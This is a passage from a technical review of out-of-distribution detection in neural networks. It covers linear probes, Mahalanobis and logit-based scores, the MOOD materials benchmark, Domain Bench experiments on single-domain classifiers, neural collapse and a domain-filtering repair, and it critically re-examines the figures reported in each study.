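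In *MOOD*, a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) call it a method bottleneck when the probe separates ID from OOD inputs but the detectors do not. A better detector could help in that case. When the probe fails too, they call it an encoder bottleneck, and developers probably need a better encoder.

### What a probe can establish

A probe that separates held-out ID and OOD inputs proves that the features contain a difference, because the probe uses that difference to separate them. A bad result is weaker evidence that there is no difference, because most studies use a linear probe, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its features and can miss differences that other detectors find. Suppose there is only one feature, and its value is −1 for half the ID inputs, +1 for the other half, and 0 for every OOD input. Any weighted sum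 then puts the OOD inputs above half of the ID inputs and below the rest, so the probe's AUROC is 0.5. But the distance to the nearest training example is 1 for every OOD input and 0 for every ID input, so a detector that uses this distance has an AUROC of 1 without any labels.

A small neural network could solve this example, but flexible probes need more labelled inputs. A failed probe shows only that training on the available examples found no successful rule of the kind the probe can express, whereas the information-theoretic limits described earlier apply to every possible score.

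### Splitting the error of ImageNet classifiers

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets (18 and 50) and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16). Their OOD sets were ImageNet-OOD, Textures (pictures of surface patterns) and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). They used the probes to split the error of the Mahalanobis score into parts:

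$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{probe}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{select}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{select}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Each $A$ is an AUROC. $A_{\text{select}}$ is the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score computed from only a few selected directions. The researchers selected them by running principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on the ID and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the highest AUROC on the OOD set being tested. If the AUROCs were 0.75 for the plain score, 0.86 after selection and 0.93 for the probe, the error of 0.25 would consist of 0.07 from indistinguishable features, 0.11 from irrelevant features and 0.07 from other causes.

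On the harder OOD sets, even the probe could not clearly separate ID from OOD inputs. Li and colleagues call this part of the error irreducible for any feature-based method, but a linear probe is not enough to establish that, as the one-feature example shows. The part of the error due to irrelevant features was large. Selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and on the two transformers it closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis score and the probe.

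A developer without OOD examples cannot make this selection, and a selection made for one OOD set may not suit another. With ViT-S/16, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. ViM and Relative Mahalanobis, two detectors designed to discount uninformative directions using only ID data, improved on the plain score for the ResNets but made little difference or did worse for the transformers.

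Li and colleagues also built an example in which the training task doesn't require the encoder to preserve the difference. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. In a plot of the two main directions of feature space, the dogs almost entirely covered the cats. A two-dimensional plot can hide a difference that lies in other directions, though, so the example doesn't show whether the encoder lost the difference or the score failed to detect it.

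### Why a distance can miss what a probe finds

An idealised case shows how irrelevant directions hurt a detector. Suppose ID features have $D$ independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. OOD features have the same distribution, except that their mean is shifted by 3 standard deviations in one direction. A probe with enough labelled examples learns to use only that direction. Its AUROC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.98$ for any $D$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

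The Mahalanobis score adds up the squares of all $D$ coordinates. The shift raises this sum by 9 on average, but the sum also varies at random, and the variance grows with $D$. When $D$ is large, the AUROC is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{9}{\sqrt{4D + 36}}\right)$$

| Coordinates | Probe | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

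The shift is the same in every row. With 1,000 coordinates, the noise in the other 999 almost drowns it out.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) proves that if ID and OOD features are Gaussian with the same covariance, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score depends on the length of the shift between their means, measured in standard deviations, and not on its direction. Someone with only ID data never observes the OOD mean, so they cannot choose the direction that separates the two distributions.

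Balachandran measured the gap between a labelled linear classifier and the best unlabelled detector in 19 settings covering images, text and scanned documents. The labelled classifier had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. Its lead was 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and usually between 0.02 and 0.10 for near OOD inputs. The largest lead was 0.29, for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. Most of these comparisons are inexact because the labelled classifier used a summary of how the network responds when parts of it are switched off, while some of the detectors used the ordinary features. In a separate test, both used the same features of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD. The labelled classifier had an AUROC of 0.953, and the best detector had 0.635.

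The gap has almost no correlation with how unfamiliar the OOD inputs are (−0.035) when unfamiliarity is measured independently. An earlier version of Balachandran's paper reported a strong correlation (−0.79), with the gap growing as the inputs came to resemble the training data. Balachandran has retracted that result, which was circular because the measure of unfamiliarity was itself an unsupervised detection score.

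The Mahalanobis score can add to the problem because it emphasizes directions with little variance, which helps only if unfamiliar inputs differ in those directions. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The Gaussian model fit the ImageNet features progressively worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. Balachandran also found that moving towards equal weights helped in most settings, by up to 0.08, although a minority did slightly better with the full covariance correction.

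### Probes that learn to recognise a dataset

A probe usually trains and tests on different images from the same OOD dataset. Memorising images therefore doesn't help it, but it can still learn what is peculiar to that dataset. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured this effect by testing each fitted rule on new images from an OOD dataset used in the fitting and on a dataset left out of it. They used 11 ImageNet networks and 6 architectures trained on CIFAR-100.

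For comparison they needed a strong detector that uses no OOD data. Their VarRatio score uses the squared Mahalanobis distance $d_c$ from an input to the mean of each class $c$, after scaling the features to length one. With higher values meaning more familiar, it is

$$S_{\text{VarRatio}}(x) = \log \operatorname{Var}_c(d_c) - \log \min_c d_c$$

A familiar input tends to lie close to one class mean and far from the others, so its smallest distance is low and its distances vary a lot. The AUROCs were:

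| Rule | ImageNet, same OOD dataset | ImageNet, unseen OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, same OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, unseen OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no OOD data | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear rule on all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |
| Small neural network on 13 summary numbers | 0.934 | 0.898 | 0.876 | 0.798 |

With a new OOD dataset, the linear rule's lead over VarRatio on ImageNet shrank from 9.8 points to 2.5. On CIFAR-100, the rule fell 6.1 points behind VarRatio, so a developer would have done better without any OOD data.

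Ordinary overfitting explains little of this. The linear rule for ImageNet had about a thousand weights and lost 7.3 points on unseen datasets, while the neural network had about 140,000 and lost 3.5. It mattered more whether a rule had information about which familiar classes an input resembled. Lee and Kang gave linear rules either an input's distances to each named class or the same distances sorted by size, which hides the names. For every network, the rules with named distances lost more on unseen datasets. Such rules can be used to identify a collection of textures by the particular ImageNet classes its pictures happen to resemble.

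These results support the claim by Li and colleagues that useful directions don't transfer between OOD datasets. They also make the probe in that study a poor target for detectors, because it was trained and tested on the same OOD datasets. Much of its lead may come from information that wouldn't help with other kinds of unfamiliar input. Some of that information may have nothing to do with meaning, because datasets also differ in cameras, framing and compression. This is less of a concern for ImageNet-OOD, whose images match the style of ImageNet.

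A mislabelled benchmark can also produce a large gap between probe and detector. Balachandran found that a Mahalanobis-type detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents, while a classifier trained with labels had 1.000. The "OOD" class was memos, but the network's training data and the detector's ID data both included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector reached 0.911.

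### Hybrids, outlier exposure, ensembles and scale

Li and colleagues argue that no small repair will make classifiers reliable detectors, because neither common kind of score directly measures whether an input is OOD. Distances measure whether the features are unusual, while logit-based scores measure whether the network is uncertain which familiar class to choose. That uncertainty can be reasonable even for a familiar image, since many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. When the researchers used only such photographs as ID data, logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also often confident about the unfamiliar "striped" pictures in Textures, and every logit-based score performed close to chance on them.

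Hybrid methods combine features and logits, which helps if the two fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues tested this by adding the normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores. The sum improved detection on Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, another hybrid method, was no more consistent.

**Outlier exposure.** This method, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, gives the classifier examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. The loss has an extra term:

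$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\text{CE}(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\text{CE}(f(x'), u)\big]$$

CE is cross-entropy and $u$ gives every class the same probability, so a network with ten classes learns to give each class a probability of 10% when it receives an outlier. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains that developers rarely have training examples that fully represent the OOD inputs they will meet, so they use a large, varied collection instead, such as general web text for a language model.

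Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with this loss, using small photographs of other things as outliers. Detection improved on most OOD sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look little like the outliers. Accuracy on images of familiar classes under covariate shift, such as blur or noise, fell by more than 10%. Training had lowered the network's confidence on a wide range of pictures, including some it could otherwise have classified.

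Adding an "unseen" class to the classifier has a similar limit. In another of their experiments, a network learned keyboards and porcupines as familiar classes, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen". It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, since they resemble cups, but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure still improved most of the detection tests, and a developer who can predict roughly what will go wrong may have suitable examples.

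Researchers train several networks as an ensemble and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the data did not determine the answer. Suppose that, for the same input, one network assigns a probability of 1 to "cat" and another assigns a probability of 1 to "dog". Their average is maximally uncertain, and all of that uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from disagreement between the networks. If both networks instead assign 0.5 to each animal, the average is the same but the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

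Li and colleagues object that more training data reduces this disagreement. They argue that with unlimited ID data, epistemic uncertainty would disappear even though OOD inputs would still exist. To illustrate, they fitted a Bayesian linear layer, which keeps a distribution over its weights, to the features of a ResNet-18. As they added training examples of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single deterministic layer.

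The experiment fits the argument well because enough data can determine every weight of a small linear layer. Whole networks are more flexible, so two can agree on every familiar input and still differ on unfamiliar ones, however much ID data they receive. An ensemble of them may therefore keep some of its disagreement. In the comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues, an ensemble of five networks had the highest AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset. The objection is stronger when an ensemble's members share one encoder or learn nearly the same features.

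Larger networks with more varied training data tend to learn more features, and Li and colleagues agree that this usually improves detection. The largest of the twelve networks they examined, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, was trained on 142 million images without class labels. Even with its features, the linear probe's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the best detector scored well below the probe.

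In a wider comparison of 54 networks, the AUROC of MSP rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%, then varied much more. Some of the best results came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the images in ImageNet-OOD, so those networks had already been trained on the "new" classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compared 56 models, also found that higher accuracy does not reliably improve detection. The interaction between model and detector accounted for more than 20% of the variation in its results.

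Balachandran accepts that detectors without OOD data cannot choose the right direction, but the near-zero gap on house numbers shows that this need not matter for far OOD inputs. Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. These methods require an assumption about that distribution, and Li and colleagues' experiments show that such assumptions easily fail to carry over.

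### Networks that predict properties of materials

The probes so far concern classifiers, mostly of images. Yu and colleagues built MOOD to test graph neural networks that represent a crystal as atoms connected to their neighbours and predict a physical quantity. Since these networks output one number, they have no class logits, and training doesn't sort their features into classes.

The benchmark covers five prediction tasks and four architectures (ALIGNN, CGCNN, SchNet and DimeNet++). Yu and colleagues divided the materials into two groups in 15 ways, six by composition (for example, whether a material contains oxygen) and nine by crystal structure. The larger group served as ID and the smaller as OOD. They dropped divisions with fewer than 50 materials in the smaller group, which left 264 of the 300 combinations of task, architecture and division. They trained each network with three random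 seeds, which set the initial weights and other random choices.

All 15 detectors performed close to chance. The best, the cosine similarity to the closest training example, had a mean AUROC of 0.531. Its mean FPR95 was 92.7%, and random guessing would give 95%. The linear probe did little better on average, with 0.543, but its results differed by task:

| Predicted property | Linear probe | Mean of 15 detectors | Best detector | Label in MOOD |
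|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | Method bottleneck |
| Shear modulus (resistance to change of shape) | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | Method bottleneck |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | Encoder bottleneck |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | Encoder bottleneck |
| Highest phonon (lattice vibration) frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | Encoder bottleneck |

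Yu and colleagues call a task encoder-bottlenecked if the probe's AUROC is below 0.55. Otherwise, they call it method-bottlenecked if the probe beats the average detector by at least 0.05, and mixed if it doesn't. The method-bottlenecked label therefore depends on the choice of comparison, and an average over 15 detectors is a weak baseline. Yu and colleagues report that the probe's lead over the best detector is only 0.031 for refractive index and 0.040 for shear modulus, so under that comparison both tasks become mixed and no task is method-bottlenecked.

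The averages near 0.60 also combine very different settings. To check whether each probe had found a real difference, the researchers shuffled the ID/OOD labels 100 times and retrained the probe after each shuffle. The probe trained on the real labels scored higher than all 100 retrained probes in 16 of 56 settings for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus. Some of these probes came close to a perfect AUROC, mostly when the presence of oxygen, or of a halogen such as chlorine, separated ID from OOD. In the other settings, nearly three quarters of the total, there was no clear evidence that the features held the difference. A task with a method bottleneck on average can therefore contain many settings that look like encoder bottlenecks.

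The same tasks had an encoder bottleneck in all four architectures. For refractive index, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.591 to 0.612 across architectures, and for phonon frequency from 0.485 to 0.521. The failures are therefore hard to attribute to one unsuitable architecture. The predicted property made a larger difference, even though the shear and bulk modulus datasets each contain 10,987 materials and used the same 15 rules. However, all four architectures are graph networks trained to predict a single number, so a very different design might behave differently.

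Yu and colleagues suggest a physical reason. Refractive index depends strongly on which elements a material contains, so a network needs that information to predict it. Bulk modulus depends mostly on density and average bond stiffness, which a network can summarise without recording which elements produced them. To support this, they measured how much the ID and OOD materials differed in composition, using standard chemical statistics instead of the network. On the three encoder-bottlenecked tasks, the probe stayed near chance even when that difference was large.

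This explanation fits perovskites less well. Nearly all materials in that dataset share one structure and many are oxides, so Yu and colleagues doubt that the smaller group is out of distribution. The network also receives the identity of every atom, so it is surprising that it keeps no linearly readable trace of whether oxygen is present. Probing the same network before training would help show whether training removed the information.

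One set of failures depended on the random seed. With one of the three seeds, seven CGCNN networks for phonon frequency gave every material practically the same feature vector, which is complete feature collapse. The same networks trained normally with the other two seeds, and the researchers averaged only over those. Someone who had trained each network only once, with the seed that failed, could have wrongly blamed the architecture or the task.

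### Detecting missing features instead of new ones

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis explains how detectors could work even if a classifier has no features for unfamiliar things. They argue that detectors based on the maximum logit, $\max_c \ell_c$, succeed mainly because an unfamiliar image lacks familiar features, not because the network detects anything new. The maximum logit is closely related to MSP.

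Suppose a network computes the logit for "dog" as three times a fur feature plus twice an ear feature, and the other classes have low logits:

| Image | Fur | Ears | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| An unfamiliar furry animal with different ears | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A dog whose ears are hidden | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A dog beside an unfamiliar object | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The detector can flag the unfamiliar animal without any feature for its ears. But it gives the dog with hidden ears the same score, so it flags that dog by mistake. It also cannot detect the unfamiliar object in the last image. Dietterich and Guyer predict both failures. They also expect that an attacker could hide a new object by adding familiar features to the background.

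Dietterich and Guyer first counted the features that an image activated above a chosen threshold. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image from a familiar class activated about 10 features, and an image from the other four classes activated about 6. They then trained a network on eight classes of everyday objects, blurred the object in each familiar image to find the features that respond to it, and tested the network on seven new classes. The features that normally raise a logit when the object is present accounted for nearly all of the variation in the novelty scores.

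Blurring also let them test the prediction about hidden objects. The maximum logit separated clear familiar objects from new ones with an AUROC of 0.671. When they blurred the familiar objects, the AUROC fell to 0.540.

They also expected the maximum logit to outperform the Mahalanobis score, because the classifier's weights select the features relevant to each class. It did on all five benchmarks, including CIFAR-10, where it scored 0.883 to the Mahalanobis score's 0.597. This is less specific evidence for the hypothesis, because noise from irrelevant directions would produce the same result. The Mahalanobis score can also outperform a logit-based score. On the colon-tissue classifiers discussed earlier, it had a much lower FPR95 than the energy score.

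The weaker response to unfamiliar inputs may depend on training the network as a classifier. In MOOD, feature vector length had a mean AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level. Yu and colleagues suggest that when a network predicts a quantity, the length may reflect the size of the predicted value rather than how familiar the material is.

If detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, networks with more specific features should detect unfamiliar classes better. Dietterich and Guyer trained networks on 10 CIFAR-100 classes and tested them on 10 others. When they added the remaining 80 classes to the training data, the AUROC of the maximum logit over the original 10 classes rose from 0.757 to 0.886. Outlier exposure would train the network to give low-confidence predictions on these extra images, but here the network learned to classify them, which gave it features that separate the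 familiar classes from more alternatives. The Mahalanobis score still reached an AUROC of only 0.588 on these networks.

A probe can separate new inputs from familiar ones just because the new inputs lack familiar features, so a successful probe doesn't show that the encoder represents what is new about an input. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors that rely only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies whose distinguishing features the pretrained encoder captures poorly. New classes that closely resemble familiar ones are especially hard for such detectors. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently assigns a new category to a similar familiar one. For example, a wolf with the same fur and ears as a dog would have a maximum logit of 5 in the table above.

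## Experiments with narrow training data and missing labels

A classifier trained only on tissue slides doesn't need to represent the fact that its input is a slide. Suppose one of its features equals 1 for every slide. That feature adds a fixed amount $w_c$ to the logit of each class $c$. If we delete the feature and add $w_c$ to each constant $b_c$ in the final layer, the predictions on slides and the training loss stay the same. The loss also doesn't depend on the feature's value for photographs of streets, because the training data contains none.

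An ImageNet classifier benefits from features that distinguish broad kinds of pictures, because its classes span many domains. The domain feature collapse theorem formalises this intuition but doesn't determine what real networks do with pictures from outside their training domain. A single group at the Rochester Institute of Technology ran the most direct experiments on that question.

### Domain Bench

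In *Domain Feature Collapse* (December 2025), Yang and colleagues assembled Domain Bench, a collection of 11 single-domain image datasets. The datasets cover colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, leaf diseases, butterflies, rocks, waste, food, clothing, playing cards and yoga poses. For each dataset, they withheld a random third of the classes and trained on the rest, repeating this five times with different classes withheld.

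The withheld classes served as in-domain OOD inputs. The out-of-domain inputs came from eight other datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenery, chest X-rays and three collections of small everyday photographs.

The experiments involved training three networks on each dataset: a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights; a small DINOv2 vision transformer, pretrained without class labels to learn general visual features; and a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. The evaluation used OpenOOD's software, so FPR95 here is the share of ID images that a detector flags as OOD when it catches 95% of the OOD images.

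The paper's abstract reports an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits for models trained on medical images. In the detailed results, however, 53.0% is the average over all eight out-of-domain datasets, for the MSP score on the colon-tissue ResNet. On digits alone the figure was 38.2%. The table shows FPR95 for that network:

| Score | Digits | Chest X-rays | Textures | Average of all eight | Unseen tissue classes |
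|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 38.2% | 3.3% | 96.1% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| Energy | 41.1% | 3.1% | 98.5% | 70.7% | 61.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7% | 12.4% | 17.8% | 13.2% | 40.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.7% | 16.7% | 13.2% | 12.5% | 40.8% |

Even 38.2% is a bad result, because a hospital that wanted to catch 95% of the digits would have to reject more than a third of its genuine slides. But the distance scores did much better than the logit-based ones on the same features. The network's features therefore contained much of the information that distinguishes tissue from other pictures, and the logits lost most of it.

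The gap was even larger for kidney tissue, where the average FPR95 was 76.6% for MSP and 3.8% for the Mahalanobis score. The food classifier's results were closer to what the theorem predicts, with 52.1% for the Mahalanobis score and 62.7% for the nearest-neighbour score, close to the 63.7% for MSP.

MSP detected chest X-rays far more easily than textures, even though X-rays, like tissue slides, are medical images. How different an image looks from a tissue slide therefore doesn't predict how well MSP detects it. Textures may be harder to detect because some resemble the patterns that distinguish one tissue from another, which leads the network to make confident predictions.

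### Opposite failures of frozen and fine-tuned features

Yang and colleagues compare these fine-tuned networks with a detector that never trains on the narrow data. It uses features from the frozen DINOv2 network to measure an image's distance to the nearest training images. The averages below exclude the rock dataset, which the researchers treat as an outlier.

| Network | Score | FPR95, other domains | FPR95, unseen classes in the same domain |
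|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | Nearest neighbour | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Nearest neighbour | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbour | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 16.2% | 59.9% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | MSP | 38.9% | 61.8% |

The frozen network almost always detected inputs from other domains, but it was poor at detecting new classes within its own domain. The fine-tuned ResNet with MSP was much worse on other domains and somewhat better on new classes.

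That comparison changes the network, the training and the score at once. The two DINOv2 rows are better evidence because both networks start from the same weights and use the same score. Fine-tuning on narrow labels raised FPR95 on other domains from 0.9% to 25.4% and lowered it on unseen classes from 79.7% to 61.9%. So training on single-domain data can damage features that a network already had.

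The researchers attribute the frozen network's failure to a lack of class-specific features. A result in their follow-up paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (March 2026), complicates this explanation. Yang and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to frozen DINOv2 features of colon tissue and found an FPR95 of 100% on unseen tissue classes. They conclude that the features retain no information about tissue type.

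But the AUROC was 0.286, well below chance, so the unseen classes tended to score as *more* familiar than the known ones. Reversing the score would give 0.714, and the nearest-neighbour score on frozen DINOv2 features had already reached 0.730 in the earlier study. The features evidently held some information that separates the unseen classes from the known ones, but the Mahalanobis score tended to rank them in the wrong order. At least for colon tissue, the bottleneck looks more like the scoring method than the encoder.

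### Detectors trained without labels

Training without labels gives a network no particular reason to keep features of the classes, just as training with class labels gives it no reason to keep features of the domain. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* tests the effect of missing labels with the Adjacent OOD benchmark, which holds out a random quarter of a dataset's classes and uses them as the OOD inputs. The in-distribution and OOD images then share the same source, style and subject matter, and differ only in class. Domain Bench later used the same idea for its in-domain tests.

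The study used three datasets: faces with seven expressions, 196 models of car, and 101 kinds of food. It compared an ordinary classifier with four kinds of detector that never use the dataset's own labels:

- **SimCLR** learns to recognise that two altered copies come from the same picture. A distance score then reads its features.
- **Rotation prediction** learns how far someone has turned a picture, again with a distance score on top.
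- **Diffusion inpainting** hides parts of a picture in a checkerboard pattern, fills them in and measures the error.
- **CLIPN** is a zero-shot detector, meaning that it does no training on the dataset. It relies on a model pretrained on captioned images and compares each picture with the names of the classes.

The results, averaged over three random splits, are AUROCs:

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
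|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with labels, MSP | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Rotation prediction, nearest neighbour | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Diffusion inpainting | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, best scoring rule for cars and food | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

On faces, every detector without labels was near chance or only slightly above it. This is because SimCLR trains a network to match two altered copies of a photograph, which it can do by recognizing whose face it is, without knowing whether the person is smiling. Heat maps of the SimCLR network showed little response around the eyebrows and mouth, where people would look to read an expression.

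The same SimCLR detector had an AUROC of 0.997 when the OOD inputs were CIFAR-10 photographs instead of unseen expressions. A developer who tested it only on a conventional benchmark would have judged it nearly perfect.

CLIPN did best on cars and food, where its pretraining data contain many captions that use the class names. It failed on facial expressions, where captions with a word like "angry" often describe something other than a face, such as a clenched fist. Its results on cars and food therefore also depend on labels, which came from the pretraining captions.

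The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, whose classes look quite different from each other. With a quarter of those classes held out, SimCLR with the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.776, against 0.853 for the classifier. Training without labels can preserve the relevant features when they also help with the training task. This fits Ahmed and Courville's earlier finding that rotation prediction improves detection, because they added it to a classifier's training rather than replacing the labels with it.

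Labels helped only partly, as the classifier's FPR95 on unseen expressions was still 88.2%. These experiments also test detectors rather than the features themselves, so a near-chance distance score on SimCLR features doesn't prove that the features contain no information about expressions. A supervised probe could determine whether they do.

### Measuring the collapse

*Beyond the Class Subspace* looks at the features directly. It measures how many directions of feature space the training data actually use. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the variances of the features along their principal directions, and let $\hat\lambda_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ be each direction's share of the total. The effective rank is

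$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

If five directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective rank is 5. If one direction has 90% of the variance and another has 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4, because the second direction contributes little.

The extreme case is neural collapse, which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) described in classifiers that keep training after they classify every training image correctly. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean, so variation within classes becomes negligible. As *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) summarises, the class means also spread as far apart as possible, and the classifier's weights line up with them. With $C$ classes, the features then occupy only $C-1$ directions.

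Yang and colleagues measured the effective rank of features from ResNet-50s trained on eight single-domain datasets, and the share of the features' variance that lies within classes. The features have 2,048 dimensions. The last column of the table comes from the paper's separate results on out-of-domain detection.

| Dataset | Training classes | Training images | Effective rank | Variance within classes | Mahalanobis FPR95, other domains |
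|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6 | 46,650 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| Fashion | 7 | 31,500 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Food | 67 | 50,250 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 52.2% |
| Tissue (kidney) | 5 | 108,060 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 7 | 14,625 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Yoga | 4 | 2,307 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 30.2% |
| Garbage | 6 | 2,310 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 14.5% |
| Rock | 5 | 1,245 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 46.5% |

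In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes, which the researchers classify as severe collapse. The Yoga dataset is a borderline case. Its features vary along few directions, but images of the same pose still differ a lot along them, so the features don't show neural collapse.

The networks trained on Rock and Garbage did not collapse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of pictures within each class, and treat the two datasets as controls that confirm their theory. Dataset size could also explain the result, because the three datasets with the most variance within classes, Rock, Yoga and Garbage, are also by far the smallest. All the networks trained for 300 passes over their data in batches of 256, which comes to about 1,500 updates for Rock and 127,000 for Tissue. The Rock network may not have trained long enough to collapse, and it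 classified only 66.5% of its test images correctly.

Collapse also doesn't predict where detectors fail. Features collapsed severely on Tissue, Fashion and Colon, yet the Mahalanobis score did best on those datasets. Rock had the highest effective rank but the second-worst result. If low rank were the main cause of poor detection, Rock should have been among the easiest datasets.

The features outside the class subspace help explain this. OOD images had more energy there than ID images in 38 of 40 data splits, including 28 of the 30 splits from the six collapsed datasets. Training had reduced the variation of ID images in those directions more than it reduced the response to OOD images. The Mahalanobis score magnifies deviations in low-variance directions, so even a small response can stand out. Logit-based scores are mostly unaffected by these directions, and the energy score, which is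 one of them, had an FPR95 of 79.2% on Tissue.

Evidence from broader training data also suggests that collapse can help a detector, even when it makes the features less useful for new tasks. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared two layers of one network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The more collapsed layer had an average detection error of 69.5% over eight other datasets, compared with 90.6% for the less collapsed one. When the researchers reused the features to classify those datasets, the more collapsed layer did worse, with an error of 84.4% compared with 57.4%.

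Collapse may still do harm on narrow data. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on a single domain, its effective rank fell during training while FPR95 tended to rise. Supervised contrastive learning also made out-of-domain detection worse on average, raising FPR95 from 25.6% to 32.0% for the Mahalanobis score and from 35.0% to 44.4% for nearest neighbours. Sun and colleagues had found a large improvement from such training on CIFAR-10, whose classes are much more varied. These results do not isolate collapse as the cause, since many properties of a network change together during training. A repair that targets the missing features can test the explanation more directly.

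### Domain filtering

The first repair, from *Domain Feature Collapse*, gives the two kinds of OOD input to two different encoders. It works as follows:

1. Compute frozen DINOv2 features for all the training images, and record each image's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour.
2. Choose a threshold that 99% of these distances fall below.
3. When a new image arrives, measure its distance in the same way. If it exceeds the threshold, flag the image as OOD immediately.
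4. Otherwise, pass the image to an ordinary detector that reads the fine-tuned classifier's features.

With nearest neighbours as the second detector on the ResNet-50, average FPR95 fell from 25.8% to 2.5% on other domains but hardly changed on unseen classes (64.4% to 64.3%). ReAct is a detector that clips large activations before it computes the logits. On the colon classifier, its FPR95 fell from 61.2% to 0.7% on other domains and rose from 39.0% to 40.6% on unseen tissue classes. The filter helped less with the Mahalanobis score, where FPR95 fell from 16.2% to 11.8%.

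Yang and colleagues present this as strong evidence for their theory, but it is fairly weak causal evidence because the filter doesn't change the classifier's features. The result shows that another encoder can tell the domains apart, so the test images weren't inherently hard to distinguish. The classifier's own features may still have kept the difference, and the Mahalanobis results suggest that they often did.

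DINOv2 may recognise the everyday photographs in the test because it trained on similar ones, so the researchers included chest X-rays as a check. Frozen DINOv2 features separated colon tissue from X-rays with an FPR95 of 0.1%, though the researchers regard both as unseen domains for that network.

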